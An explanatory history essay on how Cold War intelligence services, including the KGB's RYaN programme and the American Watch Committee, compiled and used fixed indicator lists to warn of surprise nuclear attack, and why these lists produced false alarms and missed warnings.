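# Fixed indicator lists in nuclear early-warning intelligence and their false alarms

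## Warning of a surprise nuclear attack, and what an indicator list is for

During the Cold War, intelligence services on both sides kept written lists of things the other would probably do before launching a surprise nuclear attack, and told people to watch for them. This was part of warning intelligence, which judges whether another state is preparing to attack and reports that judgement to someone who can act on it. Many entries on the lists were military and fairly obvious, such as mobilising troops or sending submarines out of their usual areas. Others came from ordinary civilian life. Officers of RYaN, the Soviet-led programme of the 1980s to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack, were interested in how late the lights burned in a ministry and what a blood bank paid its donors.

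Intelligence services developed indicator lists because the few people who decide on a surprise attack do so in secret. A spy in the room or a copy of the order would reveal the decision, but few services ever have either. The KGB, the Soviet state security service, and its East German partner looked for agents who could report an American decision. They had none, so they fell back on things that anyone could see and count, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German files on RYaN with commentary. This was possible because carrying out a decision to attack leaves traces. In the textbook *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002), a long-serving American warning analyst, writes that an attacker must at a minimum supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and send the order.

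This reasoning is stronger for some attacks than for others. Preparations for an invasion are usually visible for weeks, but those for a missile strike may not be. Indicator lists therefore suited slower kinds of war, though both sides were using them to watch for the fastest kind, a nuclear missile strike. In RYaN's time, about a third of American strategic nuclear forces stood on permanent alert, and crews could ready the rest at short notice. Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article in the CIA's journal, accepted that a Soviet strike with missiles alone would need so little preparation that there might be almost no indicators to see.

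### The terms

An indicator is something that analysts have identified in advance as a step an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as calling up reservists. An indication is a report that somebody has observed an indicator or something like it, for example a traveller's report that the men of one town have received their call-up papers. An indicator list is the written set of indicators that observers watch for.

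American writers differed over how closely an indicator had to be tied to an attack. Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, also in the CIA's journal, kept the word "indicator" for major actions the Soviet Union had to take before it was ready to fight. Grabo's definition also includes steps it might take. If observers can be confident that a required step has not happened, they have good evidence that no attack is near, but the absence of an optional step means little. Grabo warned that even a great mobilisation might involve only a small fraction of the entries on a long list, and that collectors would see fewer still.

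Strategic warning is notice that an enemy is preparing an attack, before any weapon is launched. For example, several weeks before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968, American analysts reported that the troops were ready to invade if Moscow thought it necessary. Tactical warning is notice from radars or satellites that weapons are on their way, as when a radar crew in the Arctic picks up approaching bombers. A launch sensor detects a physical event, but only once the attack is under way. An indicator list tracks human activity, which nearly always has several possible explanations, but it can give a government days or weeks to disperse its forces, negotiate, or let the other side know that it has noticed. The two kinds of warning are not always easy to separate. Grabo wondered whether a message sent in the early afternoon of 20 August would have been strategic or tactical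 warning, and Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that American agencies have never used the word "warning" consistently.

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that nobody is preparing or making, while a missed warning is a failure to warn of real preparations. Both happened in Korea within about a year. Davis recalled that warnings about North Korea reached Washington repeatedly before June 1950, and that each time the army's activity north of the border proved to be preparation for manoeuvres. In June similar activity came before an invasion. Grabo wrote in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that the invasion caught the agencies largely by surprise. Yet in her textbook she also mentions analysts who had forecast it from indications, and a newcomer who retorted that they could not have done a very good job, since no one believed them. Both accounts can be true, because a forecast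 that persuades nobody outside the analyst's office does not warn the government.

A baseline is the normal level of an activity, against which an analyst judges a change. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet navy did not keep a surface squadron in the Mediterranean year-round. A few years later one was always there, so a number of ships that would have been alarming in 1966 had become routine.

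A pre-emptive strike is an attack that a government launches because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The strike is still pre-emptive if that belief turns out to be wrong.

### What a list offers, and when it is fixed

Most people who might see war preparations would not recognize them. An embassy clerk in Moscow who found some underground stations closed, and fire engines missing from their usual stations, would have little reason to mention either. Together, though, the two sights might support a suspicion that the city was in the last stages of civil defence preparation, so Patton wanted to give such people short lists of their own. He planned another for foreigners travelling by rail, limited to what a passenger could see from the window.

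A list also helps analysts keep small reports. An analyst will probably discard a single odd report unless the list already has a heading to file it under until related ones arrive. Grabo observed that reports that looked doubtful or even ridiculous on arrival could become important months later, provided someone had kept them. Analysts can also draw up a list in quiet times, so that they don't have to start working out what would count as evidence of war during a crisis, when they face a flood of paper and constant demands for briefings.

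Grabo was nonetheless unenthusiastic about the finished lists. She thought that the people who compiled a list learned more from it than those who received it, and she denied that ticking off entries had ever produced a warning.

A written indicator list is fixed only if new evidence rarely changes it. Patton regarded his lists as guides that quickly went out of date, and American analysts rewrote parts of theirs after watching how the Soviet army mobilised against Czechoslovakia. The KGB, by contrast, asked its London officers to monitor the price of donated blood, although British donors are unpaid and there was no price to monitor. An entry like that stays on a list only when people who know the country cannot get it removed. A list can also become outdated less visibly, when its wording still makes sense but the baseline behind it has changed, as happened in the Mediterranean. The KGB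 was aware of the general problem, and in August 1984 Lev Shapkin, one of its deputy directors for foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the indicators needed to be revised and made more precise.

### One sign, from the window to the leader

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for British intelligence, went to London in June 1982. Before he left, a headquarters expert on NATO briefed him on the signs to watch for. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the Soviet war scare (Fischer, 1997), reports that these included lights burning late in government offices and military installations.

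An indicator can be flawed before anyone observes it, because the chosen sign may also have ordinary causes. Officials planning a war would presumably work late, but so would officials finishing a budget, and E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky’s Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?* notes that British defence staff stay into the night at some periods anyway. The observer may also misread the sign. A man who drives past once and counts forty lit windows learns nothing unless he knows how many are lit on a normal night, and he cannot tell a planner from a cleaner. He can also miss real preparations, since the planners may be in a basement or another building.

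He then reports "lights on in many offices at eleven," which is accurate but leaves out his suspicion about the cleaners. His cable may also wait in a queue. Patton complained that delays between collecting and evaluating warning information were often unacceptable.

A report of lit windows goes to a watch office, which is staffed day and night by duty officers who read incoming reports and alert the analysts to anything abnormal. The duty officer knows tonight's reports better than anyone, but he has probably never seen last winter's, when the same windows may have been lit for a month. He can also be misled by what Grabo called false confirmation. If a journalist mentions the lights to a Soviet diplomat and to an East German agent, two reports arrive by separate routes and seem to come from two witnesses.

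When a ministry's lights are on late at night, the analyst has to work out why. People accept evidence that fits their beliefs more readily than evidence that does not, so analysts will see war planning or budget work depending on whether they expect war or peace. Even an unbiased analyst can be misled, because the ministry may be working late in response to something alarming that the analyst's own armed forces have just done. Military and political leaders do not always tell their intelligence services what they are doing, and without that knowledge a defensive reaction can look like the start of an attack.

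The analyst's judgement usually passes to superiors and to a committee, which may soften it until everyone can sign. Grabo thought that in real crises a minority had been right more often than the majority. The wording also causes misunderstandings, because "probable" and "likely" suggest quite different odds to different readers, even colleagues who have discussed the evidence together.

Finally, the political leader must know that he has been warned and believe the warning enough to act. Proctor (2024) treats persuading him as a function of warning separate from watching for an attack. Persuasion can fail even when every earlier step has succeeded. In the winter of 1939–40, an informant in German military intelligence repeatedly told the Dutch attaché in Berlin when Hitler meant to attack in the west. The dates were correct when he gave them, but Hitler kept postponing the attack. By May,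 the warnings had come to irritate the government in The Hague. According to Davis, the deputy chief of Dutch intelligence responded to the final warning by telephoning the German military attaché for reassurance. The attaché's wife reassured him, and he went home a few hours before the invasion.

### From 1941 to the Pershing II

The Soviet Union and the United States both entered the Second World War as victims of surprise attack, though neither was surprised because it lacked information. Before Pearl Harbor, American intelligence read at least some of the signals as pointing to a Japanese campaign in Southeast Asia. Japan was preparing that campaign as well as the attack on Hawaii. Stalin had detailed and timely warnings of the German invasion of June 1941, but he assumed that Hitler would send an ultimatum first and would not fight on two fronts. German deception encouraged these assumptions.

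Stalin also distrusted spies, because an enemy could feed them lies, and preferred indirect signs that seemed hard to fake. Fischer relates that Stalin's chief of military intelligence proposed surveying mutton prices in occupied Europe. An army bound for a Russian winter would need sheepskin coats, and slaughtering the sheep would flood the market with mutton and lower its price. But Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not prepare for winter fighting. The story comes from the defector Viktor Suvorov, whose history of 1941 many historians dispute, but it illustrates how an indicator fails when an attacker does not make the preparations a sensible one would.

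Fischer suggests that Stalin's successors learned from the German invasion of 1941 to assume the worst, and built RYaN on that rule. American practitioners disagreed about whether to follow such a rule. Davis expected the warning analyst to argue for the worst case. Grabo rejected this as a general method because people would soon stop listening to a service that always offered the most alarming reading, but she agreed that some dangers are grave enough to report even when they are improbable.

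Long-range missiles then shortened the time available. In a February 1983 cable, the KGB calculated that the Soviet Union would have about 20 minutes to react after detecting a launch from the United States and working out the missiles' direction. It estimated that the Pershing II, an accurate medium-range missile that the United States was about to station in West Germany, would reach its target in four to six minutes. Tactical warning that short leaves almost no time to think, so the KGB wanted to detect the decision to attack before any launch. Patton had seen years earlier that this would be difficult, because missiles reduce the visible preparations for an attack as well as the warning time.

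By then relations were worse than they had been for many years. From February 1981 American aircraft and warships probed close to Soviet borders, and that summer an allied fleet of 83 ships slipped past Soviet surveillance into northern waters. These operations exposed gaps in the Soviet Union's technical warning systems, and Fischer thinks RYaN's human observers were partly meant to fill them. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield, and Yuri Andropov, the former KGB chief who now led the Soviet Union, accused him of preparing a first strike. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The Pershings and new cruise missiles were due in November. NATO wanted them to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe and to show that America would defend its allies, but Soviet planners saw them as weapons that could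 hit their command bunkers.

It is harder to establish how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Fischer concluded in 1997 that their fear was genuine, but the East German files have since complicated this. In 1981 Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and in May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Writing again with Schaefer and colleagues, Fischer concluded more mildly that the leaders were nervous but not terrified.

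Even moderate fear could have been dangerous, depending on what Moscow meant to do with a warning. The stated purpose in the February 1983 cable was to gain time for retaliation. Fischer doubts this, because a government that believed it had learned of an attack in advance would hardly wait to be hit. He infers from the cable's emphasis on very early notice that Soviet commanders probably intended to destroy the Pershings on the ground if the signs pointed to war. If he is right, a mistaken reading of the signs could have led to a Soviet first strike.

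## How American, British and Canadian services compiled and used their lists

Western indicator lists were already more than thirty years old when RYaN began. In the spring of 1948, after the communist coup in Prague, British analysts gave the Americans their checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. The Americans expanded it to 112 indicators. The Joint Intelligence Committee in London, where British intelligence chiefs agreed on their assessments, then cut the American version to 81 (Sayle 2025, *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*).

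The US government still had to decide who would examine the evidence. From late 1949, each agency was supposed to name two "Check List officers" to follow the entries. The State Department wanted a committee whose members would compare and debate reports. Its officials worried that a formally approved list of indicators would make monitoring mechanical, though they conceded that lists made it more systematic. The agencies were still negotiating the committee's charter when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950.

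That spring, two small groups of American analysts had noticed more and more indications that the communist bloc was preparing to attack somewhere. Grabo (1972) writes in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, the classified manual on which she based her later textbook, that their informal reports circulated little and probably never reached policymakers. Within weeks of the invasion, officers of the three armed services were meeting weekly to compare indications, and the State Department, the CIA, the FBI and the Atomic Energy Commission soon joined them. This group became the Watch Committee, which reported on the danger of communist attack until 1975.

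### Compiling a list

Compilers began by supposing that Soviet leaders had decided on war, and asked what those leaders would then have to do. Patton broke the exercise into four questions: which steps the Soviet Union could not avoid; which it would take only after deciding to fight; what evidence analysts would accept that a step was under way, given what their sources could see; and how, in a crisis, analysts could tell a precaution from a preparation for an attack. A list is little help with the last question, because a government that fears an attack and one that plans an attack may both call up reservists.

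Grabo describes three kinds of knowledge that went into the lists. Logic and history supplied the general steps that any attacker must take. Knowledge of Soviet doctrine added detail. For example, analysts who learned how Moscow meant to protect its population in a nuclear war could write specific entries on civil defence. The third and best guide was the country's behaviour in a recent crisis, preferably one that had ended in fighting, because when a crisis fades, nobody can be sure afterwards which troop movements were preparations for war.

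The compilers then broke each general step into things that observers could look for. "Mobilization of manpower" might become a dozen entries or more. This made the list more useful, but also filled it with signs several stages removed from an attack, which Grabo called "indications of indications". New cards for reservists, for example, may mean that a call-up is coming, but the call-up may be a partial mobilisation or only refresher training. The cards may also mean only that an office has changed its paperwork.

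Grabo advised compilers to keep indicators they did not expect to observe, because a collector might learn of even a well-hidden step by luck. A blank entry could therefore mean either that nothing had happened or that nobody was in a position to see it. The Americans did remove some preparations that were so slow that their connection with any particular attack was doubtful. Grabo mentions the start of a large submarine-building programme as a doubtful sign of this kind.

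Patton planned four sets of lists. The first would state the major actions in broad terms. The second would give details by function, with separate lists for long-range bombers, ground forces, diplomacy, civil defence, military medicine and even the weather service. The third would set out what each kind of source should look for, such as changes in Soviet broadcasting. The last would name particular bases and units, such as an elite bomber unit, where any activity would matter. He admitted that his office had not yet produced anything satisfactory on missiles, the weapon that made surprise most dangerous, but hoped to do better once Americans had more experience of operating their own.

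He also sorted indicators by how close they seemed to war, in four stages from long-range preparations to steps that might immediately precede an attack, so that an analyst could see from the list how far the enemy's preparations had advanced. By 1972 most American lists had dropped these stages, because events kept departing from the order. In 1956 the Soviet army compressed all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt into a few days. In 1968 some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May. A defector from one of them said his regiment had issued ammunition to the troops on 9 May and then taken it back. An analyst who had learned of this at the time and trusted the stages would have expected an invasion more than three months too early.

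### Collectors and files

Every military attaché, an officer posted to an embassy to report on the host country's forces, was supposed to carry an indicator list, but Grabo wrote that in practice it was one more document to keep in the safe. Headquarters almost never sent attachés a question tied to a numbered entry. They could never check many of the entries, and the ones they could check were too general to help. They usually knew better than the compilers what was abnormal where they lived, and the odd things they saw rarely fitted a heading and needed explaining at length. Grabo thought attachés needed headquarters to warn them that a crisis might be coming, tell them precisely what to look for and where, and let them ignore routine requests. She saw more promise in short lists for particular cities, if people with detailed local knowledge wrote them.

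Grabo had firm views on how to file the reports that reached Washington. She thought duty officers should copy out the original wording with its source and date, because later summaries mostly repeated old information. Analysts should file each item under the day the event happened rather than the day the report came in, and use broad headings written in pencil. She warned against opening a file for every entry on the indicator list, which would leave the analyst with many empty folders and many reports that didn't fit any of them.

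The tool Grabo trusted most was a chronology, a dated running record of every fact, rumour or oddity that might bear on an attack, including what the analyst's own side had done. It could show that seemingly unrelated reports dated from the same few days, which might reveal when the enemy had made a decision. Unlike a checklist, a chronology has room for events that nobody predicted. It also takes a great deal of work, and she conceded that analysts would have no time to compile one in a sudden crisis, when it would be most valuable.

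### The weekly committee

The Watch Committee's permanent staff worked at the National Indications Center, which was set up in 1954. In Patton's time the center had 25 people, including intelligence officers from each major agency who held the rank of colonel or naval captain. A duty officer was on watch around the clock.

The centre and the agencies worked on a weekly cycle. They screened incoming reports from Friday until noon on Monday, and the staff sent out a provisional agenda that afternoon. Each agency held a preparatory meeting on Tuesday. The committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. Its members were generals, senior colonels and their civilian equivalents, and they cleared the wording with their chiefs that afternoon. Analysts commented on the full report on Thursday, and the printed version went out on Friday morning,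 as the next cycle began. Major American commands overseas ran similar committees and sent their reports to Washington.

Patton thought the routine was cumbersome but worth the trouble, because people who argued over small matters every week could agree quickly on a large one. The committee sometimes gave the White House a conclusion less than an hour after being summoned. He also believed that joint discussion prevented false alarms, since most "flaps" began when someone outside intelligence read too much into a single event.

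The same discussion could weaken a real warning. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026), a history of American analysis in the 1970s, quotes a CIA background paper that called the committee's report bland and blamed the compromise language used to cover disagreements between agencies. Grabo, who worked on the staff, saw the same problem. The centre had no printing shop or communications of its own, so a warning analyst could publish only what the larger agencies would accept, and they had often already published a contrary view. Able people tended to leave. A long run of correct reports also proved little about the system. Grabo estimated that things were normal about 95 per cent of the time, so a report that nothing unusual was happening would usually have been right even if no information had come in.

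The committee also needed to know what American forces were doing, or it might mistake a Soviet reaction for a Soviet plan. CIA officials raised this within months of the centre's creation, and the dispute reached the president. According to Sayle, the National Security Council ruled that the committee should be told of all significant American military and diplomatic moves. The ruling was not followed during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Grabo recalls that warning analysts learned immediately about the Soviet missiles in Cuba but could not find out about American deployments to Florida, which thousands of servicemen and their families knew about. Months later, officials still refused to give the analysts the dates of the American alerts, which would have helped them work out when Moscow might have realised that the missiles had been found.

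### What London and Ottawa did instead

The British relied less on checklists and more on regular written assessment. In 1950 their Joint Intelligence Committee started the Perimeter Review, a weekly survey of events around the edges of the Soviet bloc. Its first purpose was to identify and evaluate any indicator of Soviet preparations for war, but it served other purposes too. Critics in Britain and Washington repeatedly accused the committee of being poor at warning.

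Canada's intelligence chiefs at first rejected indicator lists. In 1950 their staff proposed collecting indications from the armed services and reviewing them regularly, but the chiefs preferred periodic papers on the "Imminence of War". They changed their minds after Canadian officers visited the US Air Force's indications room in 1953. Under the new plan, every research officer would have a master list and send in a card, marked urgent, whenever he came across something on it. There were two lists, one of signs that the Soviet Union was becoming readier for war and one of signs that war or an attack on North America was imminent. Together they had hundreds of entries. Military intelligence objected that Canada had few sources of its own, that American reports would arrive late, and that Canada would only be repeating the Americans' work. The chiefs went ahead in December 1953, partly to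 be ready to handle whatever the Americans sent.

G. G. Crean, who chaired the Canadian committee, saw a more mechanical version of the method in March 1954 at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs. The staff there had a wall board with a place for every indicator. Each time they judged a report to be an indication, they put in a plug, and as an indicator's plugs accumulated, its colour changed from yellow to red to black. No report counted for more than another. After six months the staff photographed the board and started again.

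Crean thought that the board could show physical facts, such as a new airfield, but not a political situation. He also noticed that plugs accumulated without anyone rechecking whether the early ones still meant what they had seemed to mean. He wrote that the whole board might turn black without a war following. His second objection applies to any running total, on a wall or on paper, because the total will keep rising in peacetime unless someone removes indications that have turned out to be harmless.

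Canada's trial, which began in May 1954, kept the American idea of lists but turned the results into a weekly briefing and summary, which the Canadians likened to the British review. Crean also feared that, because Canadian and American air defences were linked, commanders at Colorado Springs might call an alert before his committee had seen the intelligence behind it. He wanted allies to pass on urgent reports at once so that each could make its own assessment. This was a sensible safeguard, but it was limited where Canada depended on American reports for its evidence. By 1972 the three countries also shared indicator lists, which they reviewed periodically.

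### Why a list is not a scorecard

A score would have been convenient for busy officials, and Patton remarked that a surprising number of people thought warning could be done mechanically. Grabo gave several reasons why it could not. War can follow a low count, because most entries on a long list either never appear or go unseen. The steps just before an attack are among the most important and the least likely to be discovered in time. Every crisis also produces developments that are on no list and so would not add to the score.

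Entries also differ greatly in weight. Grabo imagined a report that a front-line company had received tactical maps of the territory across the border. An analyst might never see such a report in his career, and if it came he would not need a list to know that it mattered. Other reports have no fixed meaning. An offer to negotiate during a military build-up may be a real attempt to avoid war or a way of gaining time. Grabo also doubted that a computer could add up the indicators.

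She did think a list was useful once an analyst already suspected trouble. He could sort the steps on it into those that had been taken, those that definitely had not, and those he knew nothing about. The unknowns would give him questions for collectors, such as whether anyone in the region could find out if the army had requisitioned lorries from civilian firms. The analyst would use the list to guide the search for evidence, but would still make the judgement himself.

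In reaching a final judgment, Grabo gave most weight to an extraordinary build-up of forces. She argued that governments seldom go to such expense without intending or expecting to use the forces, but allowed that a government might get what it wanted by threats, without fighting. The principle also works better for armies than for nuclear missiles.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia was a favourable test, because the preparations were large, slow and close to the West. Soviet troops were on the border from early May, and in June more entered the country for an exercise. In late July, when a major deployment into Poland began, American and other friendly tourists saw the columns and told the US embassy, but could not describe them well enough for analysts to tell combat units from supply convoys. American intelligence still knew exceptionally well which units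 were where, although it did not identify several until after the invasion and probably underestimated the force that had come for the exercise.

Analysts had more trouble interpreting the build-up. They reported several weeks beforehand that the troops were ready if Moscow chose to invade, but this did not settle whether it would. Davis recalls some people arguing strongly that the world's condemnation would deter Moscow. They were assuming that Soviet leaders would weigh the consequences as they did themselves.

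Davis nevertheless offered the report as an acceptable example of what strategic intelligence could achieve. Grabo cited the same invasion as proof that plentiful, high-grade information does not guarantee a firm warning. Their judgements differ because they applied different standards. The report correctly described a capability, which gave policymakers time to consider their response. Grabo wanted an assessment of whether Moscow had probably decided to use force, and the report's judgement on that was conditional.

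Ticking off more indicators on the list would not have supplied the missing evidence, which concerned a political decision. For the units that had been waiting since May, many indicators would have looked much the same in June as in mid-August, and troops already in position may give little sign of when the decision has been made.

### Why revision lagged

The revisions after the invasion drew on what Grabo considered the most useful evidence since the Second World War of how the Soviet army mobilised and supplied itself.

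Earlier revisions had also lagged behind events. The first lists treated the Soviet Union, China and their allies as a single enemy. During the 1950s, agencies and commands wrote so many special lists, for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and elsewhere, that at the end of the decade Washington began trying to replace them with a few agreed ones. By 1972 there were separate lists for the Soviet Union and China because the two countries had split.

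One reason for the delay was a shortage of evidence. Grabo counted only a dozen or so crises in twenty years that were worth studying as warning problems, and few analysts had worked on more than two or three. The best information about Soviet methods came from senior defectors and secretly acquired documents, and it could be months or years old when it arrived. Specialists in several agencies then had to approve any change, and changes to the shared lists needed approval from specialists in all three countries.

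Offices also discarded what they had learned. Most analysts' files on China's intervention in Korea had been destroyed by the time Grabo wrote. For ten years hardly anyone asked for studies of the Soviet reaction to the Hungarian revolt, until demand revived in the summer of 1968. Because analysts seldom consulted a list in quiet times, an outdated entry could stay on it for years without causing trouble. When analysts revised a list after a crisis, they drew on the lessons of that crisis, which might not apply to the next. The occupation of a neighbouring ally by land forces, for example, was a poor guide to a missile attack on the United States.

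### The war of October 1973 and the end of the Watch Committee

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Their armies had massed at the front, but American analysts mostly took the movements for exercises and defensive precautions. Marchio treats this as a plain failure to warn. As in 1968, analysts saw the troops but misread their purpose. This time, though, they gave too much weight to the harmless explanation and did not give policymakers even a clear conditional warning.

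The Watch Committee was also badly placed to help. It mainly watched for attacks by communist states, and followed the Middle East chiefly because the Soviet Union might become involved. In 1972 a Pentagon study had already called for a drastic restructuring of the committee and its centre. After the war William Colby, the new Director of Central Intelligence, took up the problem. One idea was to appoint official devil's advocates to argue against the majority view on important questions. Senior colleagues doubted that dissent could be made routine, and Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on it.

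Colby did change how warnings reached their readers. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser and secretary of state, complained in August 1974 that after every crisis officials could read the intelligence that had been available, but that too often it had not reached him or the president. The lesson, according to a staff paper, was that policymakers "are not warned unless they are told they are being warned". In September 1974 Colby began issuing Alert Memoranda, each a short document about one possible crisis. He issued 15 in the first year. Aides to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the memoranda seldom contained anything new but focused his attention, and would soon lose their effect if the number rose much.

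In March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff, planned to have ten analysts, replaced the Watch Committee and the National Indications Center. It worked in the Pentagon and dealt mainly with the danger of military action by the Soviet Union, its allies, China or North Korea. It produced a monthly report and sent collectors a weekly Alert List of matters to concentrate on. Because the list changed every week, it could hardly become fixed the way a master list can, but it depended on someone choosing the right questions each time.

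The new arrangements needed continued attention from senior leaders, which they lost after Colby left in early 1976. No Alert Memorandum appeared between August 1976 and December 1978, which included much of the unrest leading to the fall of the Shah of Iran. The Strategic Warning Staff was still operating in 1982, the year before Able Archer 83.

### After the Cold War

The lists lost their main subject when the Soviet Union collapsed. Kimmelman, a New York police lieutenant, writes in the thesis *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (2017) that policymakers increasingly wanted tactical warning, with details of what would happen and when. In 2011 the Director of National Intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, and Marchio dates the end of the formal American strategic warning structure to that year.

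Some organisations have since tried to write indicators for other kinds of threat. In 2015 the US Army's Special Operations Command began to develop signs for the "gray zone" between peace and war. Its analysts look for a person or group with a new motive, conditions that make action more likely, an opportunity, events that might trigger a move, and growing momentum. Kimmelman adapted these signs for police and homeland security, and suggested watching things like food prices, social media activity and internet searches. These may well help to show where trouble is building, but they are much weaker signs of a particular attack than the issue of live ammunition, because prices and searches change all the time for ordinary reasons.

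Warning work continues without the old committee. NATO (2026) reported that the civilian and military intelligence heads of all 32 allies met in Brussels that November, but the meeting is not evidence of whether their analysts use lists. In 2002, Grabo thought that the end of the Cold War had changed the targets of warning far more than its typical errors. These errors, in her view, included neglecting minority views and unlikely but grave threats. Marchio has called for a new review of how well American intelligence is prepared to warn. He suggests that artificial intelligence might partly serve as devil's advocate by testing alternative assumptions and exploring outcomes that analysts consider improbable.

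## The KGB's catalogue of signs of a nuclear attack

The KGB seems to have known little about the American lists. According to Schaefer and colleagues, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of its foreign intelligence branch, defended slow progress on RYaN in October 1983 by telling East German colleagues that even the United States had not completed such a system. If he meant a list of signs of attack, the United States had had one for decades.

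The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) survives in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. It lists almost two hundred things that observers might notice before an American attack, from missile submarines leaving port to museums closing. By 1984, the KGB had been working on RYaN for five years.

### How RYaN began and ended

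RYaN has several possible starting dates. In 1979 the KGB asked a research institute in its foreign intelligence branch to look for new ways to get early warning of a Western first strike. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then KGB chairman, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told a conference of senior KGB officers that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. Schaefer and colleagues treat this as the programme's secret announcement, although the conference discussed much else, and the order to allow no surprises also covered terrorism, morale and the construction industry. From 17 to 21 May 1982 the heads of the allied intelligence services met in Moscow and drew up recommendations for detecting an attack early. Miles suggests in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* that this meeting may have been the official start. Colom Piella (2024) points out in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*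 that the East German records do not mention RYaN by name until January 1983.

At first the KGB had little to share with its allies. The Stasi's *Issues to Discuss with the Leadership of the KGB of the USSR* (1983) described Moscow's guidance as too general to be of much practical use and proposed asking for model catalogues of indicators. The guidance also covered only a surprise strategic strike, while the East Germans thought a war in Europe might start in other ways. In February 1983 the KGB cabled its London officers seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. That month the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, considered a catalogue of "surprise criteria" and thought it too narrow, according to Miles. Viktor Chebrikov, who now ran the KGB, replied that the work was not finished.

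By October the institute had filled seven binders with possible indicators, but Kryuchkov admitted that the KGB had still not made the central decisions. According to Colom Piella, these included which indicators to choose and how much weight to give each. Colom Piella and Miles therefore think RYaN was still only a research project when NATO held Able Archer 83 a month later.

In July 1984 the KGB gave the programme a permanent staff. Wolf (1984), the head of East German foreign intelligence, recorded the details in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* after Soviet visitors explained them in Berlin. The KGB had earmarked 300 posts for RYaN across the organisation and reserved 50 of them for a new division in the department that analysed foreign reports. One section, with about 15 posts, would keep watch around the clock. Another would monitor the indicators and update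 the list, a third would judge whether events amounted to a crisis, and a fourth would coordinate everyone else. The head of the division would also be secretary of a special commission on RYaN, which Chebrikov chaired.

The East Germans copied much of this. In the Stasi's *Order Number 1/85* (1985), Mielke gave absolute priority to the early detection of an attack and put Wolf's branch in charge. The branch took more than a year to organise a situation room. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and Soviet policy was about to change.

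The KGB continued RYaN after the tension that had produced it eased. It was still compiling monthly reports in April 1989 and closed the programme only in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, called it "an atavism of the Cold War". Colom Piella offers several possible reasons it lasted so long, including bureaucratic inertia and caution on Gorbachev's part, but has no document that would establish which of them were responsible.

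### From a secret decision to a full car park

The catalogue has three levels. The main tasks, at the top, are what the KGB wanted to find out. The main measures, below them, are the steps the compilers expected Western governments to take before an attack. The special indicators, at the bottom, are smaller signs of those steps. Index numbers link the levels, so special indicator 1.1.6 belongs under measure 1.1, which belongs under task 1.

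The catalogue applies this scheme to five areas and lists 18 tasks, 57 main measures and 197 special indicators. Of the special indicators, 60 concern the armed forces, 53 politics, 47 the intelligence services, 23 civil defence and 14 the economy.

The first political task was to detect the United States preparing and making a decision to launch a surprise nuclear attack. American leaders would probably call extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, to make such a decision, so these meetings were the first main measure to detect. Outsiders could not see into the meeting room but could see signs of people travelling there, so one special indicator was a large number of official vehicles in the White House car park. Others included most council members being in Washington at the same time, former presidents arriving in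 the city, and the president seeing fewer journalists.

Each sign further down this branch is easier to observe but weaker as evidence. Lit windows at a ministry or a full car park may mean only that there is a meeting about the budget. A president who wanted to keep a decision secret could also consult a few people who already worked in the building, without filling the car park.

Some special indicators under the same measure would be much stronger evidence, such as the president consulting senators, generals and businessmen "on the issue of a military attack". However, anyone who could report what those conversations were about would hardly need an indicator list. The order to launch missiles, the most direct sign, appears under both politics and the armed forces but has no special indicators in either place, presumably because the compilers could think of nothing that an outsider might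 see.

### Submarines, visas, blood and cattle

The military entries come closest to what a nuclear attack would involve. They include maintenance crews leaving the missile launch sites, Pershing batteries moving into their areas of operation, and commanders loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that are not normally on alert. Some entries are quite specific, such as the departure of two or three missile submarines from the American base at Holy Loch in Scotland, or the towing out to sea of ships that dockyards cannot repair in time.

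Many of the intelligence entries describe how Western authorities might treat Soviet citizens, such as following them more closely, restricting their travel, refusing them visas, expelling some of them and organising demonstrations outside Soviet embassies. KGB officers abroad were well placed to notice this because it would happen to them or their colleagues. But Soviet spying was a common reason for expulsions and surveillance, so if the KGB spied harder to find signs of an attack, it would probably run into more of these signs. The intelligence entries also include additional space shuttle launches, new codes and the cancellation of American amateur radio licences.

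On civil defence, the catalogue concentrates on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the American agency for disasters and wartime emergencies, and gives its street address and the room numbers of two regional offices. The expected signs include a mass campaign to collect blood, in suburbs and rural areas as well as cities, and the dispersal of blood banks to safer places. The wording no longer refers to the price of blood, which had made no sense in Britain, but it still mentions paid donors. Other signs are vaccinations in important factories, hospitals sending home as many patients as they can, and the closing of the largest museums to protect their collections.

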